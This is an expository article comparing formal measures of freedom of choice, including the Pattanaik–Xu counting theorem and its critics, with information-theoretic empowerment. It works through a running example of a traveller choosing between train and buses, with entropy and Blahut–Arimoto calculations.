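# Counting options: formal measures of freedom of choice and information-theoretic empowerment

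## What does it mean to measure freedom by a person's options?

Formal measures of freedom of choice are rules for comparing situations by how much choice they give a person. They consider the options available, regardless of which one the person chooses. Welfare economists, who study how to assess people's well-being, and philosophers have worked on such rules since the late 1980s. Since 2005, researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in simulated creatures, have worked on a related quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions could influence what it later perceives.

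A traveller can get from a village to the city by train, red bus or blue bus. The buses differ only in colour. Each way of travelling is an *option*, something a person could choose or bring about. The *opportunity set*, or menu, is the set of mutually exclusive options from which the person can choose one, here {train, red bus, blue bus}. Taking the train rules out the buses on that trip. If the traveller could go out by train and come back by bus, "train out, bus back" would itself be an option.

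Bervoets and Gravel (2006) use a similar example in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, comparing a blue car, a red car and a train. They grant that a person who can only drive the blue car may be just as unfree as one who can only take the train. But they point out that this doesn't mean a choice between the blue car and the red car gives as much freedom as a choice between the red car and the train.

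A *freedom ranking* orders opportunity sets by how much freedom of choice each gives. The traveller's three options make seven possible sets: three with a single option, three pairs and one with all three. Economists write A ≽ B for "A offers at least as much freedom as B" and argue about which conditions this relation should meet. Hardly anyone disputes that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, stresses that the method assumes little about what an option is. An option can be an action, an action together with its consequences, or a proposition that the person can make true.

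Some philosophers want to measure freedom as a quantity, because a ranking gives only an order. In 1983 Hillel Steiner proposed the ratio F/(F + U), where F is the number of actions nobody prevents a person from performing and U is the number that somebody does prevent. If the police close the ferry and leave the train and both buses running, the traveller scores 3/4. Ian Carter later defended a version in which actions count for more the further their effects extend in space and time. Cote prefers rankings, and points out that people who disagree over how to measure freedom also disagree about what freedom is, unlike economists who disagree over how to measure inflation.

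They also disagree about what takes an option away. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, distinguishes a "negative" view, on which only interference by other people or the state reduces freedom, from a "positive" view, which looks at what the person can actually do. A traveller who cannot afford the train fare loses an option on the positive view but not on the negative one. Sen takes the positive view and adds that possessions are a poor guide to what people can do, since two people with identical bicycles are not equally able to get about if one of them is disabled. Most of the formal literature leaves this question aside. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, a survey of the axiomatic work, takes the set of options as given.

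### Why leave preferences out?

The obvious way to judge a menu is to check whether it includes the option the person likes best. There are three reasons to want a measure that doesn't require this information.

Often nobody knows what people will want. A planner who decides this year which services will run next year does not know who will be travelling, and even the travellers may not know what they will want. Carter argues, in Cote's summary, that because our ends change and we are unsure what they will be, we have reason to want a good deal of freedom now. He also argues that a liberal state that is supposed to stay neutral between ideas of the good life is badly placed to judge which options are worth having.

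The third reason is that even known preferences can mislead. Sen describes a disabled man who is contented "through resignation". Judging his situation by his satisfaction would overlook his inability to move about freely. Similarly, a villager who could never afford the train may have stopped wanting it, so a measure based on the villager's wants would show no loss if the line closed. Philosophers call preferences shaped in this way adaptive preferences. In *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, Costella argues that rankings based on a person's actual preferences may reflect this adaptation, while rankings based on "reasonable" preferences, the ones a person in that situation might sensibly have, require someone to decide which preferences are reasonable. Costella believes that rankings can still use actual preferences if they account for the value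 freedom has for self-expression.

Sen still gave preferences a role. In a 1991 passage quoted in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets 2006), he wrote that the freedom he gets from a menu "must depend to a crucial extent on how I value the elements". This is largely consistent with his earlier views. In the case of the disabled man, he objects to using contentment as the yardstick, and his 1987 lecture already holds that somebody has to weigh one ability against another. The case for leaving preferences out rests on ignorance and distortion, so it does not show that the worth of the options is irrelevant. *Freedom, Opportunity, and Well-Being* (Foster 2011) sorts the main results by whether the ranking uses no preferences, one preference ordering or several.

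Empowerment researchers had a similar motive. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say it is better to own one, even if they had no bottle to open, and without working out how owning one would change their lives. Salge and colleagues think that being rich, healthy or out of prison appeals to us partly for the same reason, which they call preparedness. They want to measure preparedness without referring to any particular task.

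### Two ways in which choice can be valuable

A corkscrew is valuable for what it might let its owner do. Choice has the same kind of value, called *instrumental* value, when having it makes a good outcome more likely. Choice has *intrinsic* value if having it matters regardless of the outcome.

Sen explains the difference with the consumer's budget set, all the bundles of goods the consumer can afford. In standard economic theory, the set is worth as much as the bundle the consumer picks, so removing every other bundle does not lower its value. For the traveller, suppose that a train journey is worth 10, a bus journey 6 and a day stuck in the village 0. If the train always runs, the full menu and the menu {train} are both worth 10, so cancelling both buses does not lower the menu's value.

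That result depends on certainty. If the train fails one day in five, a traveller with only the train can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8. Adding a reliable red bus raises this to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, so the bus is worth 1.2 even though it is never the first choice. The blue bus then adds nothing, since the red one already covers every failure. Much the same arithmetic applies when the train is reliable but the traveller's tastes are uncertain. An instrumental view can therefore explain much of our liking for open options without the claim that choice is good in itself.

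It cannot explain a loss that remains when nothing is uncertain. Sen gives the example of a person who fasts although food is available and a person who starves because there is none. Both miss the same meals, but hardly anyone would call their situations equally good. Sen suggests including the alternatives in the description of what was chosen, so that x/S means "x, chosen from S". Then train/{train, red bus, blue bus} and train/{train} are different outcomes, and someone who cares about choosing may prefer the first, even when every service is running and they would only consider the train.

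Defenders of freedom disagree about whether it is valuable for its own sake, and the disagreement has little to do with left and right. According to Sen, Milton Friedman defended free markets mainly because they are productive, while James Buchanan, also a free-market economist, thought liberties were important in themselves. Carter takes a position in between. He calls freedom *non-specifically* valuable, meaning that we have reasons to want it beyond our reasons for wanting the particular things it allows. Cote compares it with money, which is only a means but which people sensibly want before they know what they will buy. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2020) lists five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, and argues that they lead to a paradox.

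The choice of view affects the choice of measure. In a division he admits is schematic, Bervoets says that authors who take the intrinsic view look at how many options there are, while those who take the instrumental view look at how good an option the person can get. Ryan calls for a further distinction between the extent of a person's freedom and its value, since a bad option might increase the extent without increasing the value.

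### States, actions and bits

Empowerment comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines, and is defined in terms of actions and states. An *action* is something the traveller does, such as asking the ticket clerk for a seat on the train. A *state* describes how things stand at some moment, here which vehicle the traveller is sitting in at nine o'clock. Whoever sets up the problem chooses how much detail the state includes. If it recorded only whether the traveller had reached the city by noon, three reliable services would all lead to the same state.

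Actions and states can come apart, because clerks make mistakes and trains break down. A *transition probability*, written p(s|a), is the probability that state s follows if the traveller takes action a. Suppose the blue bus is off the road and a careless clerk issues the wrong ticket one time in ten:

| The traveller asks for | Ends up on the train | Ends up on the red bus |
|---|---|---|
| the train | 0.9 | 0.1 |
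| the red bus | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Entropy* is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it, measured in bits:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The sum runs over all the states, and log₂ of a number is the power to which 2 is raised to get it. If the traveller is equally likely to be on the train or the red bus, each term is −½ × log₂ ½ = ½, and the entropy is 1 bit. Three equally likely vehicles give log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If the train has probability ½ and each bus ¼, the entropy is slightly lower, at 1.5 bits, because an observer who guesses "train" will be right more often. If the traveller is certain to be on the train, the entropy is 0.

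*Mutual information* is the number of bits that observing one variable tells, on average, about another. For states and actions:

I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S|A) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known. Suppose the traveller tosses a fair coin to decide whether to ask for the train or the red bus. With a perfect clerk, H(S) is 1 bit and H(S|A) is 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the clerk instead ignores the request and tosses his own fair coin, the traveller still ends up on each vehicle half the time, so H(S) is still 1 bit. But the vehicle no longer depends on the request, so H(S|A) is also 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.

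The careless clerk in the table falls between the two. The clerk gets one request in ten wrong, so knowing the request still leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The mutual information is therefore about 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1 bit.

Mutual information alone is an unsafe measure of control because it depends on how the traveller behaves. If a traveller always asks for the train, the mutual information is 0 even with a perfect clerk, because the requests never vary. Yet the traveller could have had the red bus by asking for it. Empowerment avoids this problem by taking the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing actions, which information theorists call the channel capacity.

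The other problem is that mutual information is symmetric and doesn't measure causal influence. If a traveller has seen the inattentive clerk's list and always asks for the vehicle already written down, requests and outcomes match perfectly. The mutual information is then 1 bit, although the traveller has influenced nothing. Salge and colleagues therefore define p(s|a) by intervention, as the probability of s when the action is set from outside, independently of anything else that might affect the result.

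### Where the two measures came from

In his August 1987 lecture to the European Economic Association in Copenhagen, Sen complained that economics valued freedom only for the outcomes it produced, and he asked for an account of freedom as such. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only ranking that satisfies three plausible axioms is the one that counts options. By that rule, a traveller who can choose between a red bus and a blue bus is exactly as free as one who can choose between a train and a red bus. Much of the later work tries to avoid results like this one.

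The other line began at the University of Hertfordshire in 2005, with two papers by Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv. They wanted a general-purpose goal that could guide an animal or a robot without a specific task. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, they note that sugar around a bacterium, status among chimpanzees and money in the bank all bring more possibilities, and that Othello players do better, other things being equal, when they have more moves available. Counting the available actions seemed to them the straightforward measure, but they rejected it because different actions can have the same result, and the same action can have different results. The companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, illustrates the first problem with an agent whose hundred actions all lead to one perceived result. That agent has no control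 over the world, while one that can reliably bring about two distinguishable states has two options.

The Hertfordshire group also started from a count and corrected it, but for their own reasons. They presented the corrected measure's indifference to what actions or states mean to the agent as an advantage. Economists and philosophers had come to see nearly the same feature as the problem with counting.

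This question has become more pressing because some researchers have since given AI agents the task of raising human users' empowerment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of the capability to attain goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) tries to connect the two by expressing a person's capacity in the same units as the uncertainty about which of several goals that person has. If an assistant is to increase a quantity on people's behalf, it matters whether that quantity would go up when someone paints a bus or adds an option that no sane traveller would take. Economists and philosophers have catalogued such faults in the simple count of options for more than thirty years, and the question is whether empowerment has the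 same faults.

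## Why do three plausible axioms lead to counting?

Pattanaik and Xu rank opportunity sets, the nonempty subsets of a finite set of options, by how much freedom of choice they offer. A ≽ B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ∼ B means that they offer equal freedom, and A ≻ B means that A offers strictly more. Pattanaik and Xu assume that every set ranks at least as high as itself and that the ranking is transitive, so A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. They do not assume that every pair of sets can be compared.

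They then impose three axioms, or conditions that the ranking should meet:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: {x} ∼ {y} for all options x and y. All one-option sets tie, because a person with a single option has no choice at all.
- *Strict monotonicity*: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are distinct. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- *Independence*: if z belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change their order, and neither does taking it away again.

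The theorem, in the compact form that Ryan gives it, is that a reflexive and transitive ranking satisfies all three axioms if and only if

A ≽ B ⇔ |A| ≥ |B|

where |A| is the number of options in A. This is the *cardinality rule*, on which the set with more options always offers more freedom and sets of equal size tie. The no-choice axiom was not new. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had proposed it nearly a decade earlier, though Pattanaik and Xu did not know of their paper.

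### The proof

The cardinality rule satisfies the axioms because all one-option sets have the same count, two is more than one, and adding 1 to both sides doesn't change whether |A| ≥ |B| holds. Showing that no other ranking satisfies them is harder and takes two steps, one for sets of equal size and one for sets of different sizes.

The proof that sets of equal size tie is by induction. Sets of one option tie by the no-choice axiom. The remaining step is to show that if all sets of n options tie, then any two sets A and B with n + 1 options each also tie.

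If A and B share an option, removing it from both leaves two sets of n options each, so these sets tie. By independence, adding the shared option back preserves the tie, so A ∼ B.

If A and B share no options, we can form a set C by replacing one option in A with an option from B. C has n + 1 options and shares at least one with A and one with B. Then A ∼ C and C ∼ B by the argument just given, so A ∼ B by transitivity.

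In the traveller's case, {train} ∼ {blue bus}. The red bus is in neither set, so adding it to both gives {train, red bus} ∼ {blue bus, red bus}. The other pairs tie for the same reason. Any two pairs drawn from three options overlap, so the replacement step is not needed until there is a fourth option, such as a ferry. Then {train, ferry} and {red bus, blue bus} have nothing in common, but each overlaps with {red bus, ferry} and ties with it, so they tie with each other. Sets of three follow from the pairs. Removing the train from {train, red bus, blue bus} and {train, red bus, ferry} leaves two pairs that tie, so the original sets tie as well.

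Comparing sets of different sizes requires strict monotonicity, which covers only the move from one option to two. Independence extends it to larger sets. Since {train, blue bus} ≻ {train}, adding the red bus to both sides gives {train, red bus, blue bus} ≻ {train, red bus}. More generally, for any option a in a set A and any new option z, strict monotonicity gives {a, z} ≻ {a}. Adding the rest of A to both sides, one option at a time, then gives A ∪ {z} ≻ A.

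Finally, suppose that A has more options than B. Let F be a subset of A with as many options as B. Then F ∼ B because they are the same size, and A ≻ F because A is F with extra options, so A ≻ B.

With only the train and the two buses running, the traveller's seven sets therefore fall into three levels, with the full menu at the top, the three pairs below it and the three single options at the bottom. The ranking also compares any two sets, although Pattanaik and Xu did not assume this.

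### What each axiom contributes

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) makes the result less surprising by treating it as a theorem about addition. It represents each menu as a row of ones and zeros, with one place for each option. If the order is train, red bus, blue bus, then {train, blue bus} is (1, 0, 1). Independence then looks like separability, a standard condition in economics under which each option's contribution does not depend on what else is on the menu. This suggests measuring a menu's freedom by adding up its options' contributions. Strict monotonicity makes the contributions positive and the no-choice axiom makes them equal, so the sum ranks menus by how many options they contain.

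Without the no-choice axiom, options can contribute different amounts. Klemisch-Ahlert's *Freedom of choice: A comparison of different rankings of opportunity sets* (1993) gives each option a fixed positive weight and ranks menus by their total weight. If the train has weight 3 and each bus has weight 1, {train} ranks above {red bus, blue bus} by 3 to 2. Every such weighting satisfies the other two axioms, strict monotonicity and independence. Klemisch-Ahlert also proves that all the weightings agree about two menus only when one menu contains the other. Ranking menus by containment alone satisfies both axioms too, but it cannot compare menus that each contain something the other lacks, such as {train} and {red bus}.

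Without strict monotonicity, the ranking could treat all menus as tied, count fewer options as more freedom, or compare only menus of the same size. Foster shows that if a second option must never reduce freedom but need not increase it, only two rankings satisfy the axioms. One ranks menus by their number of options, and the other treats all menus as tied. Requiring a strict increase therefore excludes only the second ranking.

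Without independence, a ranking can reflect how options relate to each other. Suppose the first service of each kind is worth 1 and any further service of the same kind is worth 0.1. A menu with both buses then scores 1.1, and one with the train and a bus scores 2. This ranking satisfies the no-choice axiom because all single options score 1, and it satisfies strict monotonicity because pairs score at least 1.1.

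| Ranking | {train} against {blue bus} | {blue bus, red bus} against {blue bus} | {train, red bus} against {blue bus, red bus} | Axiom violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinality rule | tie, 1–1 | more, 2–1 | tie, 2–2 | none |
| Weights: train 3, each bus 1 | more, 3–1 | more, 2–1 | more, 4–2 | no-choice |
| All menus tie | tie | tie | tie | strict monotonicity |
| Further services of a kind worth 0.1 | tie, 1–1 | more, 1.1–1 | more, 2–1.1 | independence |

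Foster objects to only half of independence. He accepts that adding the same option to two menus should not reverse their order, but not that removing a shared option must preserve it. Two menus might differ in freedom until someone adds an option so good that the difference no longer matters. If independence applies only to additions, and strict monotonicity is replaced by the weaker version, the remaining rankings are exactly the counts with a cap. With a cap of ten, each option up to the tenth adds to freedom and any further options add nothing. A cap of one makes all menus tie, and a cap as large as the whole collection of options gives the ordinary count.

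Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is the key to the theorem, because it leads to some form of counting even when the other two axioms are much weaker. But this result depends on the half of independence he keeps, which the last row of the table violates. In that row, {train} and {blue bus} tie, but {train, red bus} ranks well above {blue bus, red bus}. Anyone who finds this ranking natural has a reason to reject even the part of independence that Foster regards as safe.

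### A result its authors distrusted

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) says they saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem. Such theorems usually show that no rule can meet a list of attractive conditions. One rule does meet Pattanaik and Xu's conditions, but they found it so crude that they saw this as a reason to reject or weaken some of them.

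They blamed the independence axiom. Their own example matches the traveller's, with cars in place of buses. In it, {train, red car} must tie with {blue car, red car}, although the second menu seems to offer less choice. In a passage that Klemisch-Ahlert quotes, they call the neglect of similarity the axiom's "major failure".

Giving up independence does not remove the problem entirely, because strict monotonicity by itself implies that {red bus, blue bus} offers more freedom than {red bus}. This is why the second bus still adds 0.1 in the last row of the table. Someone who thinks that a bus of a different colour adds nothing to a traveller's freedom has to reject strict monotonicity as well.

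The other main complaint is that counting ignores how good the options are. Sen and others direct it mainly at the no-choice axiom, since a person whose only option is terrible seems worse placed than one whose only option is good. It is also an objection to strict monotonicity, which implies that adding a terrible second option increases freedom of choice. Carter (2004) replies in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice* that the difficulties with the axioms disappear once we distinguish freedom from freedom of choice.

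Foster thinks the theorem describes what someone can do with very little information. If all we know about the options is that they are distinct, we can do little except count them, perhaps up to a cap. If we also know what the person prefers, supporters of the no-choice axiom have to explain why we should ignore those preferences.

Some of the theorem's limits come from its framework rather than from any one axiom. Foster reports Walter Bossert's objection that the theorem ignores uncertainty. It assumes that people always get the option they choose, so a bad option on the menu can't come about by accident. The theorem also covers only finite sets, whereas a consumer's budget set typically contains infinitely many bundles of goods. Pattanaik and Xu later extended their approach to some infinite sets, for which volume can replace the count.

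Members of the public seem more comfortable with counting than its inventors were. In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare two patients whose insurance plans offered different hospitals. Each hospital had percentage ratings for staff and comfort. When each plan offered only one hospital, one with better staff and the other more comfortable, 65% thought the patients had equal freedom of choice. When one hospital scored 80 on both ratings and the other 60 on both, 55% still thought so, though 42% thought the patient with the better hospital had more freedom. Most respondents (79%) thought that adding a reasonable second hospital to a plan increased freedom, and 55% thought that even adding a hospital rated 20 for staff and 30 for comfort to a plan with two good ones did.

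The survey also allows a rough test of independence, because one comparison repeats the 65% case with the same extra hospital added to both plans. The share who saw equal freedom was then 63%, and 72% with another shared hospital. A majority judged the plans equal in all three comparisons, though these overall shares do not show whether each person was consistent. Ferreira and colleagues found that a large majority ranked freedom by rules based on size. When they asked which plan was better overall, rules based on quality were more common. People can therefore accept counting as a measure of how much freedom someone has without thinking it measures what the freedom is worth.

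### The count in mechanism design

In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) use the cardinality rule where several people's choices interact. A *mechanism* is a procedure, such as a vote or a system for allocating school places, that turns people's reported preferences into an outcome. They consider only *strategy-proof* mechanisms, in which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. A person's menu is the set of outcomes they could bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's stays the same. Basteck and Lojkine call the number of outcomes on this menu the "cardinal index of freedom" and justify it with Pattanaik and Xu's axioms.

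Suppose the train, the red bus and the blue bus each have one seat left, and a clerk serves three travellers in a fixed order. The first can take any of the seats, the second can take either of the two that remain, and the third has to take the last one, so their indices are 3, 2 and 1. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter whose vote would decide the result has an index of 2, and any other voter has an index of 1. A voter's expected index is therefore 1 plus the probability of being decisive, which connects the count to the standard measures of voting power.

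Basteck and Lojkine adjust the count for trivial differences. They treat two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference the person might have. If none of these preferences depends on colour, the red bus and the blue bus count as one option. They present this as only a partial answer to the red car and blue car problem. If even one possible preference favours red, the buses count as two options, and the pair again offers as much freedom as the train and a bus.

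They also connect freedom to welfare. In a strategy-proof mechanism, people always get the best outcome on their menu, so adding options without removing any can never leave them worse off. Basteck and Lojkine prove a converse when each outcome could be the person's favourite. If one strategy-proof mechanism is at least as good for a person as another, whatever preferences people have, then the menu it gives that person must contain everything on the menu the other gives them.

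When neither menu contains the other, they compare sizes and assume that every strict ordering of the outcomes is equally likely to be the person's preference. A larger menu then gives a better chance of a highly ranked outcome. The second traveller, with two seats out of three available, gets their favourite with probability 2/3. This gives counting an instrumental justification, whereas Pattanaik and Xu were concerned with the intrinsic value of freedom. But the justification relies heavily on the assumption about preferences. If nearly everyone prefers the train, a menu of two buses is worth much less than a menu of the train and one bus, although both have an index of 2.

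Basteck and Lojkine measure power over other people in the same way, by counting the outcomes for others that a person could bring about. If the second and third travellers both like the train best and the blue bus least, the first traveller's choice can lead to three different allocations for the two of them together, and to two different seats for the second traveller alone.

In allocation problems like this one, they find a conflict between spreading freedom and limiting power. They consider only rules that are efficient and that no group can manipulate by misreporting its members' preferences. Under top trading cycles, in which people trade objects they start out controlling, everyone has a completely free choice for at least some preferences of the others. But one person can sometimes determine which of all the objects another receives. Serving people in a fixed order limits each person's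 power over any other to two outcomes, but it decides in advance who will have more freedom. With four or more people, none of the rules they consider can both give everyone the possibility of a completely free choice and keep power over others to that minimum.

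## What is empowerment, and how is it calculated?

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated an agent's body and surroundings as a communication line. The agent transmits by acting and receives by sensing what happens afterwards. At the ticket office, the request is the input and a seat on some vehicle is the output. In information theory, a *channel* is the table that gives the probability of each result for each action.

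The definition that Klyubin and colleagues gave in 2005 covers several steps at once. The agent carries out a sequence of n actions, written Aⁿ, and then reads its sensor, which shows the state Sₜ₊ₙ. Its n-step empowerment is

E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. The number n is the *horizon*. The formula treats a whole sequence as a single action, so an agent with three choices at each of two steps has nine "actions". Only results that the agent can sense count, which means that the choice of sensor affects the answer.

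### Why take the maximum?

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, so empowerment is defined using the distribution over actions that maximizes it. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show why making all actions equally likely would not work. Suppose that 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities, the agent reaches the second state once in a hundred tries on average, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. Yet the agent can bring about either state at will. The mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the agent chooses the last action half the time.

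*Goal Revelation as a Bridge* describes the maximising distribution as "a device for scoring the state", not a model of what the person will do. An agent that seeks empowerment calculates the empowerment of each state it could move to next and picks the action that leads to the highest. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) points out that standard controllers therefore need two distributions of actions, one for probing and another for acting. The mutual information under an agent's actual behaviour is called *effective empowerment* and can be much lower than empowerment.

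Three cases can be worked out by hand:

- The agent whose hundred actions all have the same result has 0 bits of empowerment, because the state is never in doubt.
- The agent can reliably bring about k distinguishable results. Knowing the action removes all uncertainty, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the results. That is largest when all k are equally likely, which gives log₂ k bits. With three reliable vehicles it is 1.58 bits, however many ways there are of asking for each one.
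- With the careless clerk, who gets one request in ten wrong, a traveller who tossed a fair coin had about 0.53 bits of mutual information. That is also the empowerment, because the errors leave the same uncertainty whatever the traveller asks for, and no other way of choosing makes the two results harder to predict. Asking for the train 80% of the time would give only 0.36.

Raising 2 to the power of the empowerment converts it from bits to an *effective number of options*, which is 1 in the first case, k in the second and about 1.44 with the careless clerk.

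### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Most noisy channels have no such shortcut. In 1972, Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published a method that finds the maximum by repeatedly shifting probability towards actions whose results differ most from the average.

Suppose the clerk now handles requests for the train and the red bus perfectly, but the blue bus is off the road. Anyone who asks for it gets a seat on one of the other two vehicles, depending on the toss of a coin. The calculation then goes as follows:

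1. Give each request the same probability, 1/3. Other starting values work too, as long as none is zero, because the method only multiplies probabilities and can't revive a zero.
2. Work out how often each state occurs overall. The traveller ends up on the train with probability 1/3 + ½ × 1/3 = ½, and on the red bus with probability ½.
3. For each request a, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/p(s)], which measures how far its results differ from the overall results. For the train this is log₂ (1/½) = 1. The red bus also scores 1. The blue bus scores 0, since asking for it gives the same even split as the average.
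4. Multiply each probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The weights 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 become 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.
5. Average the d values using the new probabilities to get an estimate of the empowerment. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate barely changes.

| Round | Train | Red bus | Blue bus | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
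| 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 8/17 | 8/17 | 1/17 | 0.94 |

The estimate approaches 1 bit, and the probability of asking for the blue bus approaches zero. That request adds nothing to the traveller's control because it leaves the decision to a coin toss. At the maximum, every action with nonzero probability has the same d, which equals the empowerment, and no other action has a higher d.

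Empowerment is harder to calculate in larger problems because there are so many possible action sequences. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of available actions. Five actions over ten steps give almost 9.8 million sequences. When nothing is random, however, it is enough to count the states the agent can reach, and the first experiments relied on this.

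### Mazes, a pole and a robot dog

In the simplest world Klyubin and colleagues tried, an agent on an endless grid could move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. It could reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its five-step empowerment was log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, everywhere. Adding an immovable box lowered empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits nearby, because the box blocked some paths. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could choose where the box ended up as well as where it stood. This gain disappeared if the agent could not sense the box.

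They also mapped a 10 × 10 maze. With a horizon of one step, empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end to 2.32 bits where all four neighbouring cells were open. It ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits with five steps (11 to 46 reachable cells) and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits with ten. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to be close to the rest of the maze, although the calculation covered only ten steps. Salge and colleagues later cautioned that nobody knew how generally such a local score reflects the layout of a whole world. A region with different rules just beyond the horizon does not affect the score.

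Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, then applied empowerment to a standard test in control engineering, a cart with a hinged pole on top. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and the sensor showed the pole's angle after ten pushes. For a pole starting at rest, empowerment was highest when the pole was upright. It dropped to zero beyond a critical angle, because the pole would then fall whatever the agent did. An agent that always made the push leading to the highest empowerment kept the pole balanced without being given that task.

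Some states in which the pole leaned but was swinging back up scored about 0.07 bits higher than the upright position, which is the usual goal. The agent could not reach or maintain those states with its own pushes, so it still balanced the pole.

In another experiment, they used simulated evolution to design a sensor for an agent near a signal source, with four-step empowerment as the fitness measure. Close to the source, the best designs were compact clusters of detectors that registered the agent's position. From about 12 cells away, the best designs were arcs that registered only the direction of the source. When they instead fixed the sensor and evolved the actions, many different designs did equally well.

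The last experiment used a Sony AIBO robot dog, which lay on a desk and tilted its head every two seconds while an infrared sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. The researchers sometimes put a book there. A robot can gain empowerment by knowing its situation. When the robot didn't know whether the book was there, its empowerment was between 0.52 and 2.03 bits, depending on how finely the researchers divided up the tilts and readings. Knowing this raised the range to 0.61 to 2.15 bits. The researchers then evolved a two-state memory that used only the robot's own actions and readings, selecting for higher empowerment. Where the book made a real difference, the memory's state came to track whether it was there.

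These worlds were small, and the researchers judged success largely by whether high scores fell in states they expected to be interesting. The pole is the most persuasive case because engineers had chosen the upright position as the goal long before anyone calculated its empowerment.

### Plans fixed in advance and plans that react

The 2005 definition is *open-loop*, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions at the start and carries it out without looking. This can badly understate what an agent can do in an unpredictable world. Suppose a traveller changing trains will arrive at platform 1 or platform 2, each with probability ½. From platform 1, the left-hand stairs lead to the city train and the right-hand stairs to the coast train, while from platform 2 they are reversed. A traveller who must choose "left" or "right" beforehand has an equal chance of reaching either train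 whichever they choose, so their empowerment is 0 bits. A traveller who can see the platform number before choosing can reach whichever train they want, so their empowerment is 1 bit.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a world where such feedback makes a large difference, although Salge and colleagues had expected in 2013 that it would make little difference in most scenarios. A safe corridor opens onto a square area laid out like a chessboard. On cells of one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other colour only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap where it stays for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on. Open-loop empowerment was therefore lower in the square than in the corridor, and it fell as the sequences got longer. Agents that could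 react to their position learned to travel all over the square.

*Closed-loop* versions allow for this. Gregor and colleagues replace sequences of actions with strategies that respond to what happens, and measure how much the final state reveals about which strategy the agent followed. The other approach, which *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) traces to Philippe Capdepuy's work of 2011, uses *directed information*. It adds up, step by step, what the actions so far tell about the next state beyond what earlier states already told:

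I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* takes the maximum of this sum over all strategies that may use the past but not the future. This maximum is never lower than the open-loop value, because a fixed sequence is one of the allowed strategies. When nothing is random, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable histories, so two routes to the same cell of a maze now count as separate results.

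### How far ahead to look

The horizon is the main setting the researcher has to choose. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, a predator chasing its prey uses up time and energy, which lowers its short-term empowerment, but a meal prolongs its life and raises its empowerment over a longer period.

A longer horizon does not always raise the score. Jung and colleagues calculated the effective number of options in a small world with three states, one of them a trap the agent could not leave. The trap scored 1 at every horizon. Another state scored 1.71 for one step, 2.17 for two and 2.02 for five. The third state gave the agent two distinct choices and scored 2 at every horizon. With equal probabilities for all action sequences, its score would have fallen from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, because more and more of the possible sequences ended in the trap.

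If the horizon is too long, the measure no longer distinguishes between states. An agent with enough time to get from any cell of a 100-cell maze to any other has an empowerment of log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, wherever it starts. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another.

### Large and continuous systems

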